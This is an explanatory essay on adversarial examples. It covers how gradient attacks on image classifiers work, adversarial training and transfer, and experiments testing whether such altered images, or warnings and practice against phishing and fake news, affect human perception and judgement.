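# Human vulnerability to optimised adversarial attacks, with and without warning

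## What it means to attack a classifier or a person

An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that makes its target give a wrong answer. The target is usually an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "ostrich", and the input is usually an ordinary photograph with small changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs that a well-known classifier had labelled correctly until it labelled them as ostriches, and a viewer could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

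For some years researchers assumed that adversarial images had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noting that nobody had yet done so thoroughly. Researchers have since asked whether optimised inputs can steer people, as they do machines, in what they choose and believe as well as in what they see. They have also asked whether it helps people to know that an attack is coming or to have practised on earlier ones.

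Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake. They do not require the resulting answer to differ from a person's, because that would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. They also do not require the change to be invisible, because changing what a person reports seeing involves changing what that person perceives.

It is harder to say what counts as a mistake when a photograph has been altered, because there is no real scene to settle what it shows. Elsayed and colleagues take the right answer to be the category that people gave the original picture. That works while the changes are small, but large enough changes can leave a picture of a horse no longer showing a horse, and a viewer who then answers something else has made no error. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer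 and colleagues, 2024) calls such a picture invalid. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no program can check for this, because software can only search for inputs that produce large errors, and a person has to judge whether the result still looks normal. Some of the dispute over whether people have adversarial examples at all is about what counts as a mistake.

### Computing an attack

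A neural-network classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Its loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly it classifies a picture x whose correct category is y, and is higher when the classifier assigns less probability to y. To train the classifier, an engineer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which shows how to adjust each one to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

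Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step. They kept only the sign of the gradient and moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε. In their best-known example, shifting each value by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record changed the label from "panda" to "gibbon".

Their explanation of why such small changes suffice is mostly arithmetic. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Raising each value with a positive weight by ε, and lowering each value with a negative weight by ε, raises the score by εmn. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so changes far too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the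 weights are all about equally large, the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n, and the searched-for change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast with handwritten digits. With noise so heavy that the digits were barely readable, about half were still classified correctly, while searched-for changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

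One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the picture does. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and corrects the picture after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both their attacks and their defence on it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

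Here x^t is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, called the perturbation budget. Π is the projection, which moves the picture back to the nearest allowed picture if a step has taken it outside the budget. The procedure increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. Bartoldson and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8/255 and take ten steps of 2/255. Four steps in one direction can bring a pixel value to its limit, and the projection then keeps it there unless the gradient changes sign.

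That is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wrong category they want and changes the pixels to reduce the loss.

### Two budgets on one scale

Researchers state budgets in one of two norms, or measures of the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures when each is treated as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. A reader who sees a budget of "8/255" in one experiment and "30" in another cannot tell from those figures which attacker was allowed the larger change.

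The root-mean-square change per value, which Szegedy and colleagues used, makes them comparable. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, worked with l2 budgets of up to 30 in most of their tests, on pictures of 224 × 224 × 3 values between 0 and 1. That comes to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. An l∞ budget of 8/255 allows at most 8 levels, so on this scale the l2 budget is about two and a half times as large. The ostrich pictures of 2013 needed less than 2 levels on average. At the other end, Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two unrelated photographs at about 130, or 85 levels, and they estimate that random changes of up to 30 leave people's recognition of objects intact.

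The conversion assumes an even spread, but an l2 budget limits only the total, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. A budget of 30 is enough to turn 300 pixels from black to white and leave the other 49,876 alone, which an l∞ budget of 8/255 would never allow. The effect of an l2 budget also depends on the size of the picture. On the 32 × 32 pictures common in robustness benchmarks, a budget of 30 spread evenly would change each value by about 138 levels, enough to wipe out most photographs.

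### Training against attacks, and what the attacker can reach

The obvious defence is to train the classifier on attacked pictures. This is adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss under that attack. In practice, the engineer attacks each batch of pictures with PGD, trains the network on the altered pictures with their original labels, and then computes new attacks against the updated network. A robust classifier is one trained this way, while a standard classifier is trained without these attacks.

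Training a network on attacked pictures makes it much more resistant to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack in training and reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (errors of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise), so the benefit came from training on the worst cases. The attack used in training also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step attack with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. Even their PGD-trained network, which classified 87.3 percent of clean pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten categories), fell to 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD.

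That last figure comes from a white-box attack, which the attacker computes with full access to the target's parameters. An attacker without that access can compute the attack on another classifier and hope that it also fools the target. These transfer attacks work surprisingly often. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transfer between models that differ in both architecture and training data. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one small network misclassified 20.3 percent of the digits altered to fool another, but made no errors on digits altered with stronger random noise. Attacking several models at once improves the odds, and Elsayed and colleagues cite evidence that a picture that fools five models is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth.

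But a transfer attack can also badly understate the target's weakness, as Mądry and colleagues' tests of their CIFAR-10 network show. When they ran seven steps of PGD on the network itself, its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 50.0 percent. When they computed the attack on an independently trained copy that was also robust, accuracy fell only to 64.2 percent, and with a copy that had standard training, it fell only to 86.0 percent. A tester who had only the standard copy would have reported that the network was nearly immune.

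### No gradient through a person

Nobody has a person's parameters or can compute how a person's answer would change with each pixel. Someone attacking human vision therefore needs a stand-in classifier that resembles human vision closely enough for an attack on one to work on the other. Elsayed and colleagues used standard classifiers for this in 2018, and Gaziv and colleagues compared standard and robust ones in 2023. In principle, an attacker could also search by trial and error without gradients, but each trial would need a human judgement, whereas PGD on a classifier gets the equivalent of 150,528 small experiments from a single gradient.

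A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. If an attack works on people and the pictures are valid, people have that weakness. If it fails, either people resist such attacks or the stand-in was poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Gaziv and colleagues therefore call their measurements lower bounds. They also leave open how far the weak points they found are shared by everyone, which matters because a stand-in built on pooled data reveals little about one viewer's peculiarities.

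The vocabulary of adversarial attacks fits less well outside vision. A fraudulent email or a persuasive argument has no pixel budget, and for a belief or a choice it can be hard to say which answer is wrong. The vocabulary still applies to an attacker who searches for inputs that influence a target, and to a target that may or may not have been prepared.

### Four kinds of preparation

People can prepare for an attack in ways that an image classifier cannot, but discussions of "prepared" or "attentive" people often fail to distinguish between four of these ways.

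A longer look might help a viewer correct a mistaken first impression. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones, as Elsayed and colleagues note, and a very brief glimpse gives the feedback little time to act. However, Bartoldson and colleagues observe that people may fail to find the right category even with extra time if the attacker computed the picture on a robust classifier.

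People can be warned only that an attack is coming. They can also be told what it aims at or how it works, which gives them something to look for. Psychologists use "forewarning" both for a notice that an attempt is coming and for a notice of what it aims at. People can also practise on examples. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested training in which people sort many true and fake news items and get feedback. Inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened and refuted form of a manipulation, usually combines knowledge of the method with some practice.

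The distinctions matter in practice. In early experiments described in Scientific American, researchers wrote a short cartoon about phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted source. People who read it just after falling for a simulated phishing email were much less likely to fall for later ones, and they retained the lesson a week later. People who received the cartoon by email, with no simulated attack, remained very likely to fall for phishing emails. Both groups got the same information, so the difference must come from having been fooled or from the attention this prompted.

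In adversarial training, the engineer recomputes the worst-case attack against the current classifier for every batch. No person has ever had this kind of practice. People practise on a fixed set of items that somebody chose in advance, and a comparison between a robust classifier and a "trained" person has to allow for that difference.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

A warning can change a person's sensitivity to attacks, their response criterion, or both, and a count of successful attacks doesn't show which changed. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes a person deciding whether something is present as having only noisy evidence, and saying yes when that evidence passes a threshold. This threshold is the response criterion, and the person can move it, for instance when missing an attack would do more harm.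 Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence that attacks produce and the evidence that harmless inputs produce.

Both come from two proportions, the hit rate H (attacks that the person flags) and the false-alarm rate F (harmless inputs that the person flags):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the person is more willing to call anything an attack.

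Suppose that someone sorts 100 phishing emails and 100 genuine ones, and then gets a warning which has one of two effects:

| | Phishing emails flagged | Genuine emails flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Afterwards, if only more suspicious | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Afterwards, if only more discerning | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

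The suspicious reader catches more attacks than the discerning one, and so would score higher on a test made up entirely of attacks. But the suspicious reader sorts 134 of the 200 emails correctly, the same number as before the warning, while the discerning reader sorts 162 correctly. Suspicion may still be worth having if a missed attack would be disastrous. When attacks are rare, though, most of the emails the suspicious reader flags would be genuine. Among 1,000 emails of which ten are phishing, the suspicious reader would flag about eight of the ten and also 495 genuine ones.

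Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games designed to inoculate players against fake news. Players did not get better at telling comparable true and fake items apart, but they called more items of both kinds false. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports the same result from four further replications, in which belief in true tweets fell as much, or nearly as much, as belief in false ones.

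The criterion can also shift without a game. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who were falsely told they were doing badly raised more false alarms, with no significant change in sensitivity. Caution alone does not always protect people. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, participants behaved cautiously in both experiments but remained vulnerable to phishing because they could not distinguish fraudulent emails from genuine ones well enough.

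## Altered images seen briefly and without a time limit

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested people under conditions that favoured the attack. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which is four times the 8/255 common in robustness tests and enough for a viewer to notice, and showed each picture for about a sixteenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested maximum changes as small as 2 levels, with no time limit on viewing. Their team included all seven of the 2018 researchers.

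Elsayed and colleagues measured how often people named the wrong object under a time limit. Most of the later experiments removed the limit but tested for a weaker effect, whether an alteration influences people's choice between two nearly identical pictures. Their results therefore don't show how often people would name the wrong object without a time limit.

### Ten networks and an artificial retina

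Elsayed and colleagues computed their attack on ten standard networks at once. All ten had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 narrow categories such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The researchers pooled some of these into six broad categories that anyone would recognise, and paired them: cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, broccoli with cabbage. For each photograph they searched for the change that would make the networks assign it to the other category of its pair. The attack raised the probability that the ten networks together gave to this target category:

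$$P_{\text{ens}}(y\mid X)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log P_k(y\mid X)\Big)$$

Here P_k(y|X) is the probability that network k gives to category y for picture X. Because the average is over logarithms, a single network that gives the target a tiny probability greatly lowers the combined figure, so the search has to find changes that work on all ten networks. The search used the stepwise procedure behind PGD, with steps of 2 levels. For the main test, the researchers kept only the pictures that fooled every network.

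They also put a model of the retina in front of the networks. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a viewer would miss an attack that relied on fine detail at the edge of a picture. The retina model blurs each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, using measurements from macaques and the geometry of the set-up, in which a picture about 15 cm wide appeared on a screen 61 cm away. The gradient passes back through the blur, which steers the search away from details that the viewer could not have seen.

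Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retina layer and the number of networks were important for fooling people, mainly because variants of one cat picture looked less dog-like to them without the layer or with fewer networks. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the retina layer but could not detect a reliably strong gain from it, which weakens the case for its importance.

### Sixty-three milliseconds and a mask

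Thirty-eight people from the researchers' institute, none of them involved in the team's projects, took part in the first experiment. Participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, then saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each, which cut short further processing of the picture. They had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

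The short exposure had two purposes. Given enough time, people almost never mistake a clear photograph of a cat for a dog, so a small influence from the alteration would not show up in their answers. At 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, and a small influence can show up as a few more mistakes. The short exposure also limits feedback in the visual cortex, which probably makes human vision more like the networks, since they pass information in one direction only.

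Any visible change can make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones would prove little. The control needs the same amount of change, with the same contrast, colours and texture, but not fitted to the picture. Elsayed and colleagues made this control by turning the perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps every value in the perturbation the same, but a change meant for a cat's ear, for example, now falls somewhere near the bottom of the picture.

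Flipping the perturbation removes nearly all of its effect on networks. Elsayed and colleagues report in their slides that two networks outside the group of ten correctly classified 96 to 100 percent of the clean pictures, 85 to 95 percent of those with the flipped perturbation, and 6 to 17 percent of those with the perturbation the right way up. One of the two networks had had adversarial training but did barely better than the other.

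People also did worse with the perturbation the right way up, though by far less. In an analysis published later, Veerabadran and colleagues estimated that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on attacked pictures than on pictures with the perturbation flipped (a 95 percent interval). The interval is based on 91 averages from the 38 people, each of whom could do up to three of the tasks. Accuracy was lower on the attacked pictures in 61 of the 91 cases. The difference was very clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

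Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which neither available answer was correct. They took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered it towards "dog" or "cat" with a slightly larger budget of 40 levels, and showed it during a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the attack's target category more than half the time in all three pairs, most often for spiders and snakes. A reviewer of the paper suspected that the bias might arise simply because cats and dogs look alike in a glimpse. But the experimenters altered equal numbers of these pictures towards each category, so such confusion would have led participants to choose the target category only 50 percent of the time.

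### The same cats and dogs with no time limit

Another reviewer asked how people would do with a longer or shorter time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answer this for the cats and dogs. Fifty people from an online platform sorted the pictures with no time limit and got 13.5 percent of the attacked ones wrong, compared with 8.9 percent of the flipped ones.

That gap of 4.6 points falls inside the interval for brief viewing. The comparison is loose, because the brief-viewing figure pools three pairs of categories and comes from different people, tested in a laboratory. Even so, the gap fits badly with the 2018 paper's claim that the pictures fool people who are short of time but not people who have plenty. The evidence for that claim was mostly how the pictures looked, which the researchers invited readers to check for themselves. They also surveyed 13 participants by email about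 one picture of a spider that people often took for a snake.

Veerabadran and colleagues are cautious about their own result, and accept that the position of the perturbation may explain some of the effect in the original experiment. The flipped perturbation differs from the original only in position. If the attack makes its heaviest changes over the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, it hides them, while the same changes upside down may fall on the background. People would then make more errors on attacked pictures because they could see less of the animal, even if their vision shared no weakness with the networks.

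The pictures for which both answer choices were wrong are better evidence on this point, since hiding an aeroplane gives people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". But the effect still required brief viewing and a perturbation budget of 40 levels.

### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a named category. Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Because both showed the same subject, such as a cat or an omelette, participants could not choose by the subject alone, and even a faint influence from the alteration could affect their choice.

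They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. At 2 levels the alterations are about as small as those in the ostrich pictures of 2013. They computed each alteration to survive random rotation, shrinking and shifting of the picture, because participants at home sit at different distances from different screens.

| Experiment | The two pictures | Question | Participants | Bias above the 50 percent of chance |
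|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to raise the networks' confidence in "cat", and the same cat altered to lower it | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette with that alteration mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

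The last column gives 95 percent intervals, and the omelette stands for a range of objects. In all three experiments, the bias grew with the budget. It was reliable for all four categories or category pairs in each experiment, though it was stronger for some than for others.

Experiment 2 uses a natural question, but its attack might have done nothing more specific than sharpen or blur the photographs, since sharpening a photograph of a cat might make it more cat-like and blurring it less so. Experiment 3 rules this out by returning to the flipped control, with the perturbation flipped left to right. This is stricter than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. Two equally large changes can still differ in how visible they are, so people might have picked whichever picture looked more damaged. The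 unflipped versions did look more distorted, but a further test by Veerabadran and colleagues indicated that people had not chosen on that basis.

Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. Shown the same two pictures, people lean towards one when asked about cats and towards the other when asked about trucks. A general preference for the sharper or stranger-looking picture would favour the same picture under both questions, so it can't explain this switch. The experiment also used pairs of things that nobody confuses, such as sheep and chairs or elephants and clocks. The question is rather silly, though, since neither omelette looks like a cat, and participants may have understood it in different ways.

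The researchers also checked whether a few odd pictures produced the whole result and whether conspicuous alterations, such as texture in an empty sky, worked better than inconspicuous ones. They found no good evidence of either.

Participants were told to use their own perceptual judgement and that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. Neither statement was a warning about an attack, and the experiments did not compare warned viewers with unwarned ones. Mentioning a machine may have led some participants to guess what a machine would answer, but they would still have needed to pick up something in the pictures to guess better than chance.

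### What 52 percent amounts to

With a budget of 2 levels, participants in Experiment 4 chose in the direction of the attack 52 percent of the time. A network that was not used to compute the attack did so 85.3 percent of the time on the same kind of choice. If both people and the network choose at random whenever the alteration doesn't affect them, the attack determined about 4 choices in 100 for people and about 71 in 100 for the network. Lapses of attention lower the human figure a little, but the researchers don't think they explain much of the gap.

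An effect of this size is detectable only because the experiments were large. Each participant made 96 choices that counted, for a total of more than 37,000 per experiment. With that many choices, random guessing would nearly always give a result within half a percentage point of 50 percent. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

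A live demonstration can make the effect look larger. In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, asked an audience which of two pictures with a budget of 2 looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50 percent more people raised their hands for the one altered towards "cat" than for the other, which would be a split of about 60 to 40. But he showed only one pair of pictures, the audience could see each other's hands, and he put the measured bias at 2 to 3 percent.

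None of this means that 2 percent of people saw a cat. Signal detection theory helps to show how far apart the two things are. Suppose that a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture looks varies a little from one look to the next. A choice between two pictures depends on the difference between two such impressions, which varies √2 times as much as either one does. If p is the proportion of choices in the direction of the attack, the alteration has separated the two pictures by

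$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(p)$$

in units of the viewer's own variability. For p = 0.52 this is about 0.07.

Suppose a viewer has to name the object in a single picture, and the evidence for the right answer is on average three standard deviations from the point where they would say "cat". They will wrongly say "cat" 0.13 percent of the time. Shifting the evidence 0.07 standard deviations towards "cat" raises that to 0.17 percent, a change too small for an experiment of this kind to detect. If the viewer has had only a glimpse and is already wrong 20 percent of the time, the same shift raises the error rate to about 22 percent. These viewers are invented, but they illustrate why a forced comparison and a very short exposure are both good ways to detect a weak influence, and why neither is evidence that people will misname things under ordinary conditions.

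When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures altered with a budget of 16 and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors. Elsayed and Mozer likewise describe people as still seeing the original object clearly when machines no longer identify it. So the pictures in Experiments 2 to 4 remained valid, and most of them were not adversarial examples for people by the definition Elsayed and colleagues used in 2018, because people could still give the right answer.

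Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a small bias could still matter across a large population, since software can produce such pictures automatically and in any number. Elsayed and colleagues had already imagined someone altering a politician's photograph before an election to make the politician look less trustworthy. The later experiments tested only categories of objects, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether an attack could target something like trustworthiness. Such an attack would also be difficult in practice, because a voter sees one version of a photograph, not two side by side with a question about which looks more honest. The bias will affect a decision only when the voter is already close to undecided.

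### Which networks find changes that move people

An altered image that strongly affects a network may have no effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues took a network that had not been used to create the attacks and compared, for each pair of images, how strongly the network and the participants leaned towards the attacked version. The rank correlations in the three experiments were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18, all weak but well above zero. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) address this sort of result in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, where they caution that attacks can transfer because two systems partly correspond. Transfer does not establish that the systems draw their category boundaries in the same places.

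Veerabadran and colleagues then tested which kind of network makes the better stand-in. Convolutional networks, the older design, pass small filters over the whole picture and are partly based on what biologists know of the visual cortex. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, a method first developed for text. The researchers trained both kinds on the same data to nearly the same accuracy (86.3 and 86.6 percent on ImageNet) and repeated Experiment 4 with each. People chose in the attack's direction 51.5 percent of the time with the convolutional attack and 52.5 percent with the self-attention attack, a difference that could be due to chance.

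Experiment 5 compared the two attacks directly. Another 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered by each kind of network towards the same category with a budget of 16, and said which looked more like that category. They chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

The researchers connect this with shape, which people rely on heavily. On a test that sets shape against texture, the self-attention networks relied on shape somewhat more often (46.9 against 41.7 percent). Their alterations also contained more edges, often along the contours of the object. People tended to prefer the version whose alteration had more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues had noticed by eye that their attacks broke up some edges and strengthened others, but they did not test whether the attacks worked this way.

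The preference in Experiment 5 may be partly about something other than resemblance to the category. Both versions aim at the same category, so there is no second question that should reverse the answers, as there was in Experiment 4. A version with crisper lines might win because it looks more like a picture of something. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets, but the edges did differ. It is also a little suspicious that the advantage was about 11 points here and 1 point when each attack was tested in its own version of Experiment 4, although a larger budget may explain part of that.

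These experiments seem to show that a network need not be built like the visual cortex to find changes that affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural pictures, meaning regularities that involve many pixels at once, such as the way edges line up, and not just average brightness or contrast. They cite a theoretical argument that any classifier which sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varying pictures must also have adversarial examples. If that is right, people were always likely to have some. The overlap between theirs and a network's is still surprising, because the argument does not imply it.

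### How much a longer look protects

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why the altered images didn't seem to fool people who had no time limit. Feedback in the visual cortex might make human vision robust, in which case engineers should copy it. Or networks without feedback might be poor models of how people see when they have no time limit.

The response times in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment do not show which of these explanations is right. When both answer options were wrong, the attack clearly affected quick answers but had no statistically reliable effect on slow ones. Feedback may have corrected a first impression before the slower answers, though everyone had seen the picture for the same 63 milliseconds or so. Elsayed and colleagues suggest instead that people answered quickly when the alteration had persuaded them, which fits the data at least as well.

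Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences that might make people harder to fool than the networks. One is feedback. People also learn from far richer experience than a collection of photographs, use their vision for much more than naming things, and perceive separate objects in three dimensions. For each difference, the paper cites work in which networks became more resistant when researchers made them more like people in that respect. The last three differences have no particular connection to how long somebody looks.

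In an intermediate case, Gaziv and colleagues showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds with no mask and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations made using a standard network hardly changed their answers. The largest alteration allowed in the main tests was about 20 levels on the root-mean-square scale, below the ceiling of 32 in the 2018 experiment, and each attack targeted one network instead of ten. Any of these differences could have weakened the attack, so the result can't be attributed to the longer viewing time alone.

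Time protects people fairly well against misnaming the object when attacks are computed on standard networks. Even at 32 levels, people without a time limit sorted 86.5 percent of the attacked cats and dogs correctly, compared with 6 to 17 percent for the two outside networks across the three pairs. It is unknown how much the extra time contributed, because none of these experiments showed the same people the same attacked pictures for a range of durations. Unlimited time also did not remove the slight lean in the side-by-side comparisons, where people still felt that they were guessing. A longer look seems to help much less against alterations computed with robust classifiers. Gaziv and colleagues found far larger effects with those, and the effects hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

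## Attacks on people computed with robust classifiers

Gaziv and colleagues computed attacks on four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to find out whether adversarial training makes a network a better stand-in for human vision. One version had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The versions differed only in their training, so training is the likely reason for any difference in how well their attacks worked on people.

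The photographs showed nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph the researchers computed one untargeted attack and eight targeted ones, one towards each of the other categories. They repeated this at budgets from 0.1 to 50, with 200 to 2,000 steps of PGD, and used no human answers in the computation.

Participants were 119 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds. Nine buttons then appeared around that spot in random order, and participants had unlimited time to choose the category that best described the picture. Of the 130 trials in a session, 100 were from the main test and the other 30 showed unaltered animals or plain blue circles and triangles. People who misidentified the shapes were probably not paying attention,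 so the researchers used each person's mistakes on them to correct the other answers for random responding.

Nobody warned the participants that some of the pictures were attacks. A black cross appeared when they got an unaltered picture wrong, but they received no feedback on the altered ones, so they could not learn from them.

### Answers at a budget of 30

Attacks computed on the network trained with a budget of 3 worked best on people. When the researchers ran the untargeted attack on this network with a budget of 30 (about 20 brightness levels per value, if spread evenly), about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Attacks of the same size computed on the standard network had almost no effect.

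In the targeted test, people chose the attacker's category about 60 percent of the time at that budget. Random button presses would match it 11 percent of the time, and someone who had clearly seen a dog would press "crab" much less often. The standard network's attacks again had no effect, and those from the network trained with a budget of 1 worked poorly. The network trained with a budget of 10 was nearly as effective as the best one. Its attacks needed a perturbation budget of about 11, compared with about 9 for the best network, before people chose the target more than 10 percent of the time.

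As a control, the researchers blended each photograph with a randomly chosen picture of the target category until the change reached the same budget. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 moves the first less than a quarter of the way towards the second, and the second animal is at most faintly visible. People's answers stayed at the baseline. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain the effect, which depends on where the robust network's gradient places the change.

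An untargeted attack can move a photograph into whichever wrong category is easiest to reach, while a targeted one may have to turn a fish into a primate. Gaziv and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between 90 and 60 percent as a sign that most photographs are close to at least one other category, but not to all of them.

The effect did not depend much on the photographs the attack started from. The attacks reached their target 51 percent of the time with pictures of the same animals from a different source, and 55 percent of the time with arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave 70 percent, but noise contains no animal that the attack has to overcome, and for some targets the result did not look convincing. Attacks aimed at nine new kinds of animal, using the average of the network's internal responses to 60 pictures of each, worked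 somewhat less well. Attacks aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, often produced pictures that people could recognise as either.

### How much harder people are to move

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people are more resistant than the robust network. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so for a fair comparison they also used a transfer attack on the network side. Its target was a second copy of the network, with the same design and kind of training but a different random start. The attack typically needed about twice the perturbation to change people's answers as often as this copy's.

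Part of the factor of two may come from the guide model, so it does not show that people are twice as robust. Two copies of ResNet-50 have far more in common with each other than either has with a human visual system, so an attack computed on one copy should weaken less when transferred to the other copy than to a person. Gaziv and colleagues infer from the remaining gap that better-matched models must exist.

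### Why a network that is harder to fool is a better guide

A simplified case helps explain why attacks on people start from a network that resists being fooled. Suppose a network relies on a feature of a photograph whose value is +a for dogs and −a for cats, measured as a distance in pixel space. An attacker who changes a dog picture by more than a in the right direction makes the feature's value negative, as it is for cats.

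In standard training, a feature with a = 0.1 is as useful as one with a = 20 if both reliably separate the training pictures. The network learns both kinds, and the attacker can reverse those with a small a by barely changing the picture. People presumably make little use of such features, so the attack has little effect on them. A larger budget helps less than one might expect, because the gradient still points mainly toward the features that take the least change to reverse.

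Adversarial training with a budget of 3 removes the advantage of using features that a small change can reverse. When a is less than 3, the attack used in training can reverse the feature and mislead the network, so the network does better to ignore it. The network then relies on features that only a substantial change can reverse. An attacker has to alter those features to fool it, and if people use them too, the alteration also affects people.

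The training doesn't guarantee that people use the same features as the network. A network could be robust by relying on large features that mean nothing to a person, and robust classifiers do disagree with people in other tests. Still, the 60 percent result suggests a good deal of overlap. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that people became robust through anything like adversarial training.

### Recordings from monkeys

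Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, allow a more direct test of this explanation. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted two models to recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques. One model used a standard ResNet-50 and the other a robust one. The two models predicted the neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well.

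The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in graded steps that should raise or lower a neuron's firing by increasing amounts. Firing followed the intended steps more closely with the robust model, with an average correlation of 0.86 over five recording sites, compared with 0.47 for the standard model. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 for the robust model and 0.31 for the standard one. The team also made pictures for which the two models made opposite predictions, and only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' firing.

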